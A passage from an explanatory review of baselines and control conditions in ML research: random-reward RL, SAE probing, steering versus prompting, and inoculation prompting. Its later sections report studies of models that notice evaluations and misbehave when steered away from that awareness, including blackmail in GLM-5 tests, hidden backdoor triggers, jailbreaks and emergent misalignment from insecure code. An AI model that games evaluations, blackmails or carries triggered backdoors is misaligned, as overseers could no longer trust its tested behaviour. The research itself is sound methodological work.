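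Gains from reinforcement learning on base models held up better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three versions that different teams trained from it scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. These gains of 12 to 15 points are about half the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported for true rewards, and close to the 15.3 points their model would have gained from the better prompt. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher than all three, at 82.9%. The gains did not carry over to AIME 2025, where the base model scored 8.7% and the trained versions scored between 7.8% and 10.7%.

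These scores make it unlikely that a better setup adds 15 points for every model. A gain that large would have put Shao and colleagues' model trained on true rewards at about 93%, far above any of the three trained models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the teams used different training data and methods, but it suggests that good settings help the untrained model much more than the trained one. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test models trained on random rewards, so their results don't show how much of the gain from random rewards would remain under better settings.

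### Why a random reward changes anything

A better baseline shrinks the gain from random rewards but doesn't explain it. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that takes several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. When a coin toss decides the rewards, a good answer is as likely to fall below the average as above it, so these changes should cancel out over time.

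They don't quite cancel, because GRPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, 20% in these experiments, the algorithm stops pushing it higher until the model writes a new batch of answers. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but one at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

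Before training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run it. It did so in 65% of its answers, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After the training, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. Making the untrained model begin each answer by saying it would use Python had much of the same effect, raising its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model did worse when it used code.

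When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that scores stayed flat under random rewards with two algorithms that don't have the bias from clipping. With GRPO, the score rose with one random seed and fell with another, so a single run can't establish even the direction of the effect.

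Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on bad rewards switches Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is needed and explains the effect more by how strong the model already is. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

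The prompt matters during training too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Random rewards contain no information about correct answers, but the prompt can still bring out behaviour that the training updates then strengthen.

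### Which findings held on other tasks

In *Mirage or Method?* (2025; ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested several of the surprising claims on mathematics and logic puzzles. Before training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured how often each model solved a problem at least once in several attempts. They expected weak rewards to work only where the model could already do the task.

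True rewards improved both models on every benchmark. Random rewards mostly helped where the models were already capable. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, random rewards lowered Qwen's score by 12.5 points and Llama's by 6.5, while true rewards raised them by 17.5 and 10.5. Training on one example generally worked for the same kind of task. Training only to make wrong answers less probable kept the models' outputs varied but did not always improve accuracy.

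The study also provides evidence against the contamination explanation. On puzzles with newly defined mathematical operations, neither model could complete any of the questions from partial text, yet training with random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. Memorised questions can't explain those gains, although a change in answer format still might.

This study's own mathematics results have the same baseline problem. Wu and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH-500, where Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Training with random rewards raised the score by 16.7 points to 57.5%, which is still below Hochlehnert and colleagues' score for the untrained model. Training with true rewards raised it to 71.0%, which is 6.4 points above the higher baseline and 30.2 above the lower. The two teams' setups again differ, so neither figure gives the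 true gain.

The logic results are harder to attribute to formatting. On SynLogic, a collection of 35 kinds of synthetic puzzle, true rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while rewarding the format alone left it at 1.5%.

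## Comparing steering and probing methods with cheap alternatives

Readers may not need a method even when its gain is real, like the gain from true rewards on the SynLogic puzzles. In the invented example of Team A, a sentence in the system prompt did slightly better than the team's method.

A paper that tests a method only against the unmodified model is missing a comparison with a simpler method. For steering, the simpler method is usually giving the model a written instruction. For a complicated probe, it is a simple probe such as logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

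Complaints about weak baselines predate language models. In 2009, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues found that a decade of published improvements in document search had produced no clear overall progress, largely because researchers had compared their methods with weak ones. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach could reproduce 7 of 18 neural recommender systems, and simple methods often beat 6 of the 7. In equation solving, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* reported that 79% of papers claiming to beat a standard numerical method had compared their method with a weak version of the standard one or with a weak alternative.

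The argument in interpretability has mostly been about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which take a lot of compute to train. Many researchers hoped SAEs would be useful for both probing and steering.

### Probes built on SAE features

A plain probe can use every dimension of a model's activations, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this. If those features match the right concepts, the SAE probe should do better than the plain one when examples are scarce, when some labels are wrong, or when later inputs differ from the training data.

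In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an early study, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting biology-related misuse. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary work presented at a lab meeting.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. An early version, on 60 datasets, had also found advantages for SAE probes when data was scarce or mislabelled. In the full study, they scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

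They imagined a practitioner who tries several probes and keeps the one with the best validation score. The practitioner first chooses among five kinds of plain probe, then among those five and SAE probes. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the score on separate test data. This design avoids the upward bias that comes from choosing the best of many methods by their test scores.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. SAE probes did not improve results on average with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, or when the share of positive examples varied from 5% to 95%. With wrong labels or shifted data, the validation examples no longer resemble the test examples, so the team compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels,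 and it often did worse on shifted data.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because it responded to the English phrase but not the French one.

The team also looked into why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE features. Bricken and colleagues had taken each feature's highest value in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. They had done the same with each dimension of the raw activations as a baseline, but this works poorly because a single raw dimension rarely corresponds to a concept.

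Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 tasks. These SAE probes beat plain probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. The researchers then added a plain probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and allowed both kinds of probe to use either one token or many. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the wins had depended on the weaker baseline.

The team had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines, but their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes this as a repeated pattern, with promising SAE results disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

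SAE features did help find mistakes in datasets. One feature that responded to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, their vote differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, but the single SAE feature did considerably better when both were scored only on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned. This is a real advantage, though it was measured on one dataset.

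### A test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE probes on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained the probes on some datasets and jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) and tested them on others. They expected SAE probes to work better on the unseen jailbreaks.

A plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on 3,850 examples from the new datasets. Probes that combined about 20 SAE features also did almost perfectly on familiar data but were distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half of the gap. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing this result and other negative findings on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

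The plain probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe couldn't have beaten it by a useful margin on this test. The result is strong evidence that a plain probe is enough for this task and weaker evidence about harder ones. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to clean the data, after noticing that only the harmless examples contained questions. The cleaning probably helped the plain probe, although they think they could have found the problem in other ways.

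Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that even a perfect SAE might lose this kind of test. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and then a probe limited to a few features would do badly even if those features were accurate. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and provide little evidence about whether SAEs find the right ones. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and write that they are now less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a plain probe on unfamiliar data. They still count the result against SAEs as a practical tool, because developers need to detect harmful intent.

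Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that tests with clean labels and little shift between training and test data may understate how well sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes work in real use. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with wrong labels and on shifted data and found no advantage, but only eight of their tasks had shifted versions.

Simple probes can also match complicated probes that don't use SAEs. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared ways of detecting false answers from the activations of three models. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached an average AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs. Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. They used prepared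 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so the result may not hold for mistakes in text that a model generates itself. They cite another study in which small neural networks beat linear probes on such text.

### Steering and prompting in AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods with written prompts and fine-tuning on one task, in which the model must work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steered each at two layers. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a list of labels that language models had written for SAE features.

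Another language model judges each answer. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept, how well it responds to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well if the steered model writes about bridges but ignores the question.

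Steering strength matters a lot because stronger steering makes the model follow instructions less well. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the best, and scored it on five others. The prompting baseline had no strength to tune. They had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
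|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that trains edits to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts only | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

An unmodified model would rarely mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about something else, so its score would be close to zero. Even the SAE score of 0.165 would be a gain over that baseline, but it is less than a fifth of what a user could get with a written prompt.

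The size of the model also affected the comparison. At the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698. At the later layer of Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 and prompting scored 1.072. A team that tested only the smaller model could have concluded that its steering vector was nearly as good as a prompt.

Bad labels explain part of the poor SAE result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. To correct for this, they used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. The detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor way to produce it. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only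 counted words had an AUC of 0.914.

### The rebuttal with new feature labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their posts. For each SAE feature, Jørgensen and Hansen calculated the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 occurrences and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

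Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma-2-9B with each matched feature, choosing the steering strength from 20 candidates by cross-validation. On tags from several forums, SAE steering scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting. The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they state in the text that SAE steering is not fully competitive with prompting.

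Jørgensen and Hansen choose a separate steering strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all features. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, so separate strengths probably explain little of the improvement. The choice of features seems to matter more, since even with the old automatic labels, the features Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure selected steered better than randomly chosen ones.

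Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison of SAE steering with LoRA uses different concepts for each method. They tested SAE steering and prompting on the new Stack Exchange tags, but took the LoRA score from AxBench, where LoRA had to produce AxBench's own concepts. Prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on those concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler and easier for the model to understand. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Until someone trains LoRA on the same tags, nobody knows whether SAE steering matches LoRA on them.

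SAE steering and prompting were tested on the same tags, but every tag had to match an SAE feature, which favoured SAE steering. Prompting still did better. SAE steering would do worse on concepts with no matching feature. How well it works may also depend on the model, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the SAEs available for it.

Their examples do show that some features have the labelled effect. When they steered the model towards "alcohol" and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. When they steered it towards "China" and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing, which scored 0 because the answer didn't address the question. The judge also missed some successes. For example, when steering towards "Spain" made the model write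 a code comment in Spanish, the judge found no trace of the concept.

Better feature selection has helped in other work too. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ranked SAE features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores on three models by 52.52% over an earlier selection method. This comparison did not include prompting. If AxBench's average SAE score rose by the same proportion, from 0.165 to about 0.25, it would still be far below the 0.894 for a prompt.

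### Tasks closer to real use

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and steering on more practical tasks than making a chatbot mention a bridge in every answer. These included obeying format rules, deciding when to use software tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening the model's reasoning and judging whether an agent's next action is safe. The table shows some of the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the best result from five steering methods in each row, which favours steering.

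| Task | Unmodified | Prompting | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a format rule | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| First decision about using a tool | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| First decision and follow-up both correct | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Tool use in longer conversations | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Judging whether an action is safe | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

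In the first row, steering raised the score by 36 points over an unmodified model that never saw the rule, such as "use no commas", and could obey it only by accident. That gain would look impressive without the prompting column. Cai and colleagues wanted to know whether a vector could replace an instruction missing from the prompt, and a baseline close to zero is correct for that purpose. It is a poor way to judge whether steering is useful, because a user can simply write the rule in the prompt. One rule required the answer to end with "Hope this helps!", and no steering method ever achieved this on any of the three models. Inference-time intervention, a method first used to make models more truthful, left the average score at 3.2%.

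Steering also led in several other rows, mostly by small margins. The longer tool-use test has 600 conversations, so a 1-point lead is 6 conversations. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points. The mathematics test has 280 problems, and steering's 2.9-point gain over the unmodified model amounts to 8 problems. Choosing the best of five methods would often produce a lead of that size by chance.

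On the safety task, both prompting and steering scored slightly below the 50% chance level on Qwen3-8B. The best steering score on any model was 51.1%, for Gemma-2-9B. Steering improved on the unmodified models, but none of these systems could judge safety well enough to be relied on.

Prompting was clearly better than steering at shortening the models' reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, prompting cut the length by 41.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while the most effective steering method cut the length by 3.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, one steering method cut the length by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting cut the length by 29.6% on the same model, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

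### Steering vectors under different prompts

An average score can also hide cases in which steering backfires. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual questions from 40 datasets, using two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. They applied the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the model's preference for the target answer as a difference in log-odds, and fitted a straight line to the results. An upward slope means more steering produces more of the target behaviour.

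On many datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they computed the vectors.

They also computed vectors under a neutral prompt and applied them when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In harder cases, the system prompt asked for one thing and the user asked for the opposite. Vectors that worked under the original prompt usually worked under the new ones, but less well on average, especially for the Qwen model. They worked best under new prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety uses because developers mostly want to steer models towards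 behaviour they don't already show.

### Whether prompting is a fair comparator

Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions but not to respond to steering vectors. But they accept that the comparison matters for most practical purposes. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid a subject will use whatever works, and developers have already done the training that makes prompts effective.

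*On representation steering* (2025), by AxBench's first author, Wu, recommends that every steering study start with a prompting baseline. Researchers often defend steering for its low overhead, but prompting has low overhead too. For a typical model with 7 billion weights and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token instruction adds about 2.5% to the memory needed for the context, while a steering vector adds about 0.02%. The vector therefore saves little memory, and someone has to compute it, store it and build it into the software.

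Wu also describes a case where steering could be worth using. A user can write a jailbreak that overrides an instruction in the prompt, but can't directly remove a vector that the developer adds to the activations. In the work Wu cites, steering interventions trained with one method suppressed unwanted concepts under attacks that defeated prompting. This is a better argument for steering than a high score on AxBench, which doesn't include attempts to make the model disobey.

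The argument still needs a test in the setting where prompts are expected to fail. Marks gives the example of SHIFT, a method that uses SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender. Another researcher found that deleting gendered words from the text worked about as well. Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, doubts that it would still work on subtler problems where word deletion fails. SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case both methods would fail on the same problems. Likewise, a steering method that does worse than a prompt on ordinary requests may or may not do better under attack, so researchers need to test both under attack.

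Some steering experiments are meant to test whether a particular direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour, not to produce a useful tool. Prompting can't replace steering in these experiments, because a prompt changes the activations in many ways at once. Jørgensen and Hansen value SAE steering mainly for such tests. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model, which is less suitable for products but can still confirm what a feature does. The result of such an experiment would be undermined if a random direction changed the behaviour just as much, but not if prompting scored better.

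## Control conditions that show whether the method caused the gain

A steering experiment that tests what causes a behaviour needs a control condition, such as steering with a random direction. Unlike a baseline or comparator, a control condition can show whether the component that the researchers credit caused the effect, provided that it removes only that component from the method.

### The premise that papers leave untested

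The argument from a gain to its cause has two premises:

1. The score improved when the researchers applied the method.
2. A sham version, identical except for the named ingredient, would not have improved the score, or would have improved it much less.

To conclude that an ingredient caused most of a gain, researchers need evidence that the score rises when the method includes the ingredient and that it rises much less when the same method is run without it. A comparison with the unmodified model tests only the first premise, so the second remains an assumption. Critics of research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, have complained about studies with no control conditions. Researchers who trained Qwen only on true rewards would have credited the whole gain to the correct answers, because their design could not show that random rewards also raise the score. Refusals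 credited to a safety filter may also come from the model behind it, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* by counting the two separately.

Suppose the hypothetical team whose method cut harmful answers from 60% to 20% also tries a random vector of the same length as its computed one. If the random vector cuts harmful answers only to 55%, it accounts for 5 of the 40 points, and the computed direction accounts for the other 35. If it cuts them to 25%, only 5 points are left for the computed direction. The abstract could report the same 40-point drop in both cases. With 500 requests per run, the standard error of that 5-point difference is about 2.6 points, so the team couldn't be sure that its direction worked better than a random one.

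The team also has to compare the method with the sham control directly. Suppose a weaker method lowers harmful answers from 60% to 53%, which is statistically significant, and a random vector used as the control lowers them to 55%, which isn't. These results don't show that the method works better than the control, because the two differ by only 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2.

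A single random vector is a weak control because another might do better or worse. If the team tries 19 random vectors, a computed vector that is no better than they are still has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first.

### Sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

A sparse autoencoder has too many units for researchers to check by hand whether each one matches a concept, so they usually have another language model do it. The model reads passages in which a unit is active, writes an explanation such as "words about sailing", and then uses the explanation to predict where the unit will be active in other passages. If the predictions are accurate, the unit gets a high interpretability score.

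The obvious sham control is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, with Pythia, a family of research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. One version kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model), and another randomised them too. They also used the developers' saved copies of the models from before training. For each network, they trained autoencoders using 100 million tokens of ordinary text and scored 100 units from each autoencoder.

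On the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and the autoencoder often reconstructed the activations similarly well for both. A further control used the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. A high score therefore requires a consistent connection between the text and the activations, but it doesn't require the network to have learned anything.

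A random network supplies such a connection because a given word always enters it as the same list of numbers. An autoencoder can then devote a unit to the word "because", and "active on the word 'because'" is an accurate explanation of that unit. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks, as it should if later layers represent more abstract ideas, while units in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The standard score did not capture this additional structure in the trained networks.

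The scores don't always overlap. In the smallest Pythia models, the random networks scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores separated trained from random single-layer networks, and another group found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess may be a special case, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that most words are. They recommend random networks as a routine control, which seems right even for someone who expects the trained network to score better. The control doesn't work for one popular measure, the fraction of loss recovered, which is uninformative for a random network because the network predicts text terribly with or without the autoencoder.

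Other interpretability tools share this weakness with autoencoders. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) take the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, feature attribution (which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output) and even causal analyses can produce equally plausible findings about random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a specific rival account of what the network computes.

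### Steering a model away from noticing a test

Some models can tell when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave worse in ordinary use, so developers try to suppress this recognition. They build a steering vector from sentences that describe an evaluation and sentences that describe real deployment, use it to steer the model's activations towards the deployment examples, and count how often the model misbehaves. If misbehaviour rises, they infer that test awareness had been reducing it.

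Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other tests. Anthropic's random controls had "substantially smaller effects", according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team then repeated the approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. The team used a scenario in which a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone, and steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had. For controls, it built vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to AI or testing, including a pair in which a woman places a book on the bottom shelf or the top shelf. The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from the contrast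 between evaluation and deployment, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. The summary doesn't give the actual rates.

Steering GLM-5 towards the bottom shelf typically led it to blackmail. Steering it towards the top shelf led it to frequently say that it was in an evaluation, and it didn't blackmail. These opposite effects make general damage to the model a less likely explanation than if both directions had made it behave worse. The team also monitored the model's scores in mathematics and in calling software functions to check that steering hadn't badly damaged it.

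The statements about being in an evaluation suggest another possibility, that the book vector happened to overlap with whatever GLM-5 uses to represent a test. It would then be a poor sham, because it would contain what it was supposed to leave out, and test awareness could still explain the blackmail. Other results fit that explanation less well. Increasing the steering strength didn't always move behaviour further in the same direction, and a vector could make the model mention testing less often while also making it misbehave less in the responses that didn't mention it. By Smith's account, the team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but urges caution about safety claims that rest on steering.

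The two sets of control results may not contradict each other. If Anthropic's controls were vectors of random numbers, they were weaker controls than the book vector. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√5000, or 0.014, so a random vector has almost no component along any particular direction the model uses. The book vector is the difference between two real sentences, so it is made of directions the model does use. A computed vector could easily outperform random vectors but only match a control like the book vector.

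A steering vector that outperforms every sham vector may still work through a different mechanism from the one researchers intended. For example, steering against test awareness also tends to make models refuse fewer harmful requests. The model may refuse less because steering reduced its test awareness, or because the vector overlaps with the direction the model uses for refusing. Neither would happen with a random vector, so comparing against one can't show which explanation is correct.

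*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used random neurons as a control when testing whether specific neurons cause models to remark on being tested. It identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences containing these remarks and the rest of the model's reasoning, then held 5,000 of them at their average value from the rest of the reasoning. The share of responses containing such remarks fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect, so the drop depended on which neurons were held.

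In QwQ-32B, one of the models Feng and colleagues tested, the intervention also reduced refusals. When they repeated it but preserved the part of the neurons' output along the refusal direction, the remarks stayed rare but about half of the lost refusals came back. This means that about half of the drop had come from interfering with refusal directly. The loss of the written remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the drop.

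The same study also used a probe to measure test awareness before the model had written anything. Holding 30,000 of the chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but a sham that held 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. Without the sham, the reported effect of choosing the right neurons would have been about twice its actual size.

Controls that test a rival explanation are stricter than random controls. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please. Both raised the model's test awareness by similar amounts, so the effect can't be credited to scheming in particular. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scored every response for both frameworks and found that vectors meant to favour one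 or the other were interchangeable, which scoring only the intended framework would not have shown.

It also matters which side of a contrast causes the effect. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* used a vector that runs from a human grader to an automated one. In a follow-up test, the paper replaced it with a vector that only moved the model away from the human grader, and concluded that most of the misalignment came from the idea of an automated grader. Results on a second benchmark were less clear, and stronger steering might have narrowed the gap between the two vectors.

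Comparing a steering direction with random ones can quickly show whether the choice of direction matters. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) in 16 models. A direction taken from a published probe for such behaviour worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who needed it wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to written answers, so a normal benchmark score is weak evidence that a steered model is intact.

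### A prompt that is present in training and absent at test

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits from its training data. Suppose training on a dataset would make a model answer in French, which the researchers want, and playfully, which they don't. They add an instruction to be playful to every training example and remove it at test time. Because the instruction already accounts for the playfulness, training puts less pressure on the model to become playful in general. If the method works, the model answers in French at test time without being playful.

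The treated model is tested with a different prompt from the one it was trained with, while the untreated model often isn't. Models can learn to behave in a certain way only when a piece of text from training is present. Removing any fixed prompt could therefore weaken whatever the model learned, good or bad, so part of the measured benefit may come from the change of prompt.

One control for inoculation prompting is to train the model with a fixed prompt unrelated to either trait, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and remove it at test. If the unwanted trait still weakens, the instruction to misbehave can't be the reason. Another check uses thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so the model can't tie its behaviour to one fixed text. Researchers ran both across seven setups from two papers on inoculation prompting and graded the strength of the evidence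 in each.

| What the training data taught | Irrelevant prompts weakened some traits | Inoculation weakened wanted and unwanted traits | Rewording restored at least some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capital letters | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
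| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Cheating on graded tasks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming solutions fitted to the tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive arguments from an online forum | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the test with French and playfulness, the fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits, when it should have suppressed only playfulness. Rewording the prompt restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, as should happen with real inoculation. The result was much worse for insecure code, where the model was supposed to learn the narrow task without becoming misaligned in unrelated conversations. Rewording that prompt eliminated the reduction in misalignment.

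In the study's simplest control, the researchers trained a model on insecure code without inoculation, using Qwen's default system prompt, and tested it under "You are a helpful assistant." The model was significantly less misaligned than when they used the same prompt for training and testing, although neither prompt mentions misbehaviour. Comparing inoculation with an untreated model trained and tested under one prompt therefore overstates its benefit. A fairer comparison would test the untreated model under an equally unfamiliar prompt and attribute only the remaining difference to inoculation.

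Some inoculation prompts ask for exactly what the training data shows, such as harmful medical advice. With such a prompt, the model can already produce text like the training data, so the unwanted trait fails to appear because the model learns very little from training.

The researchers who ran these controls think inoculation mostly works as intended when it works well. They couldn't say how much of the published benefit comes from the mismatch, but the share seems to depend heavily on the setup. They generally used one random seed per condition and fairly weak models. One of their baselines also differed sharply from the earlier paper's, with an untrained Qwen model scoring about 0.32 for persuasiveness instead of about 0.08. Training then lowered persuasiveness in their version and raised it in the original, probably because of subtle differences in the prompts.

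### Harmless rewording

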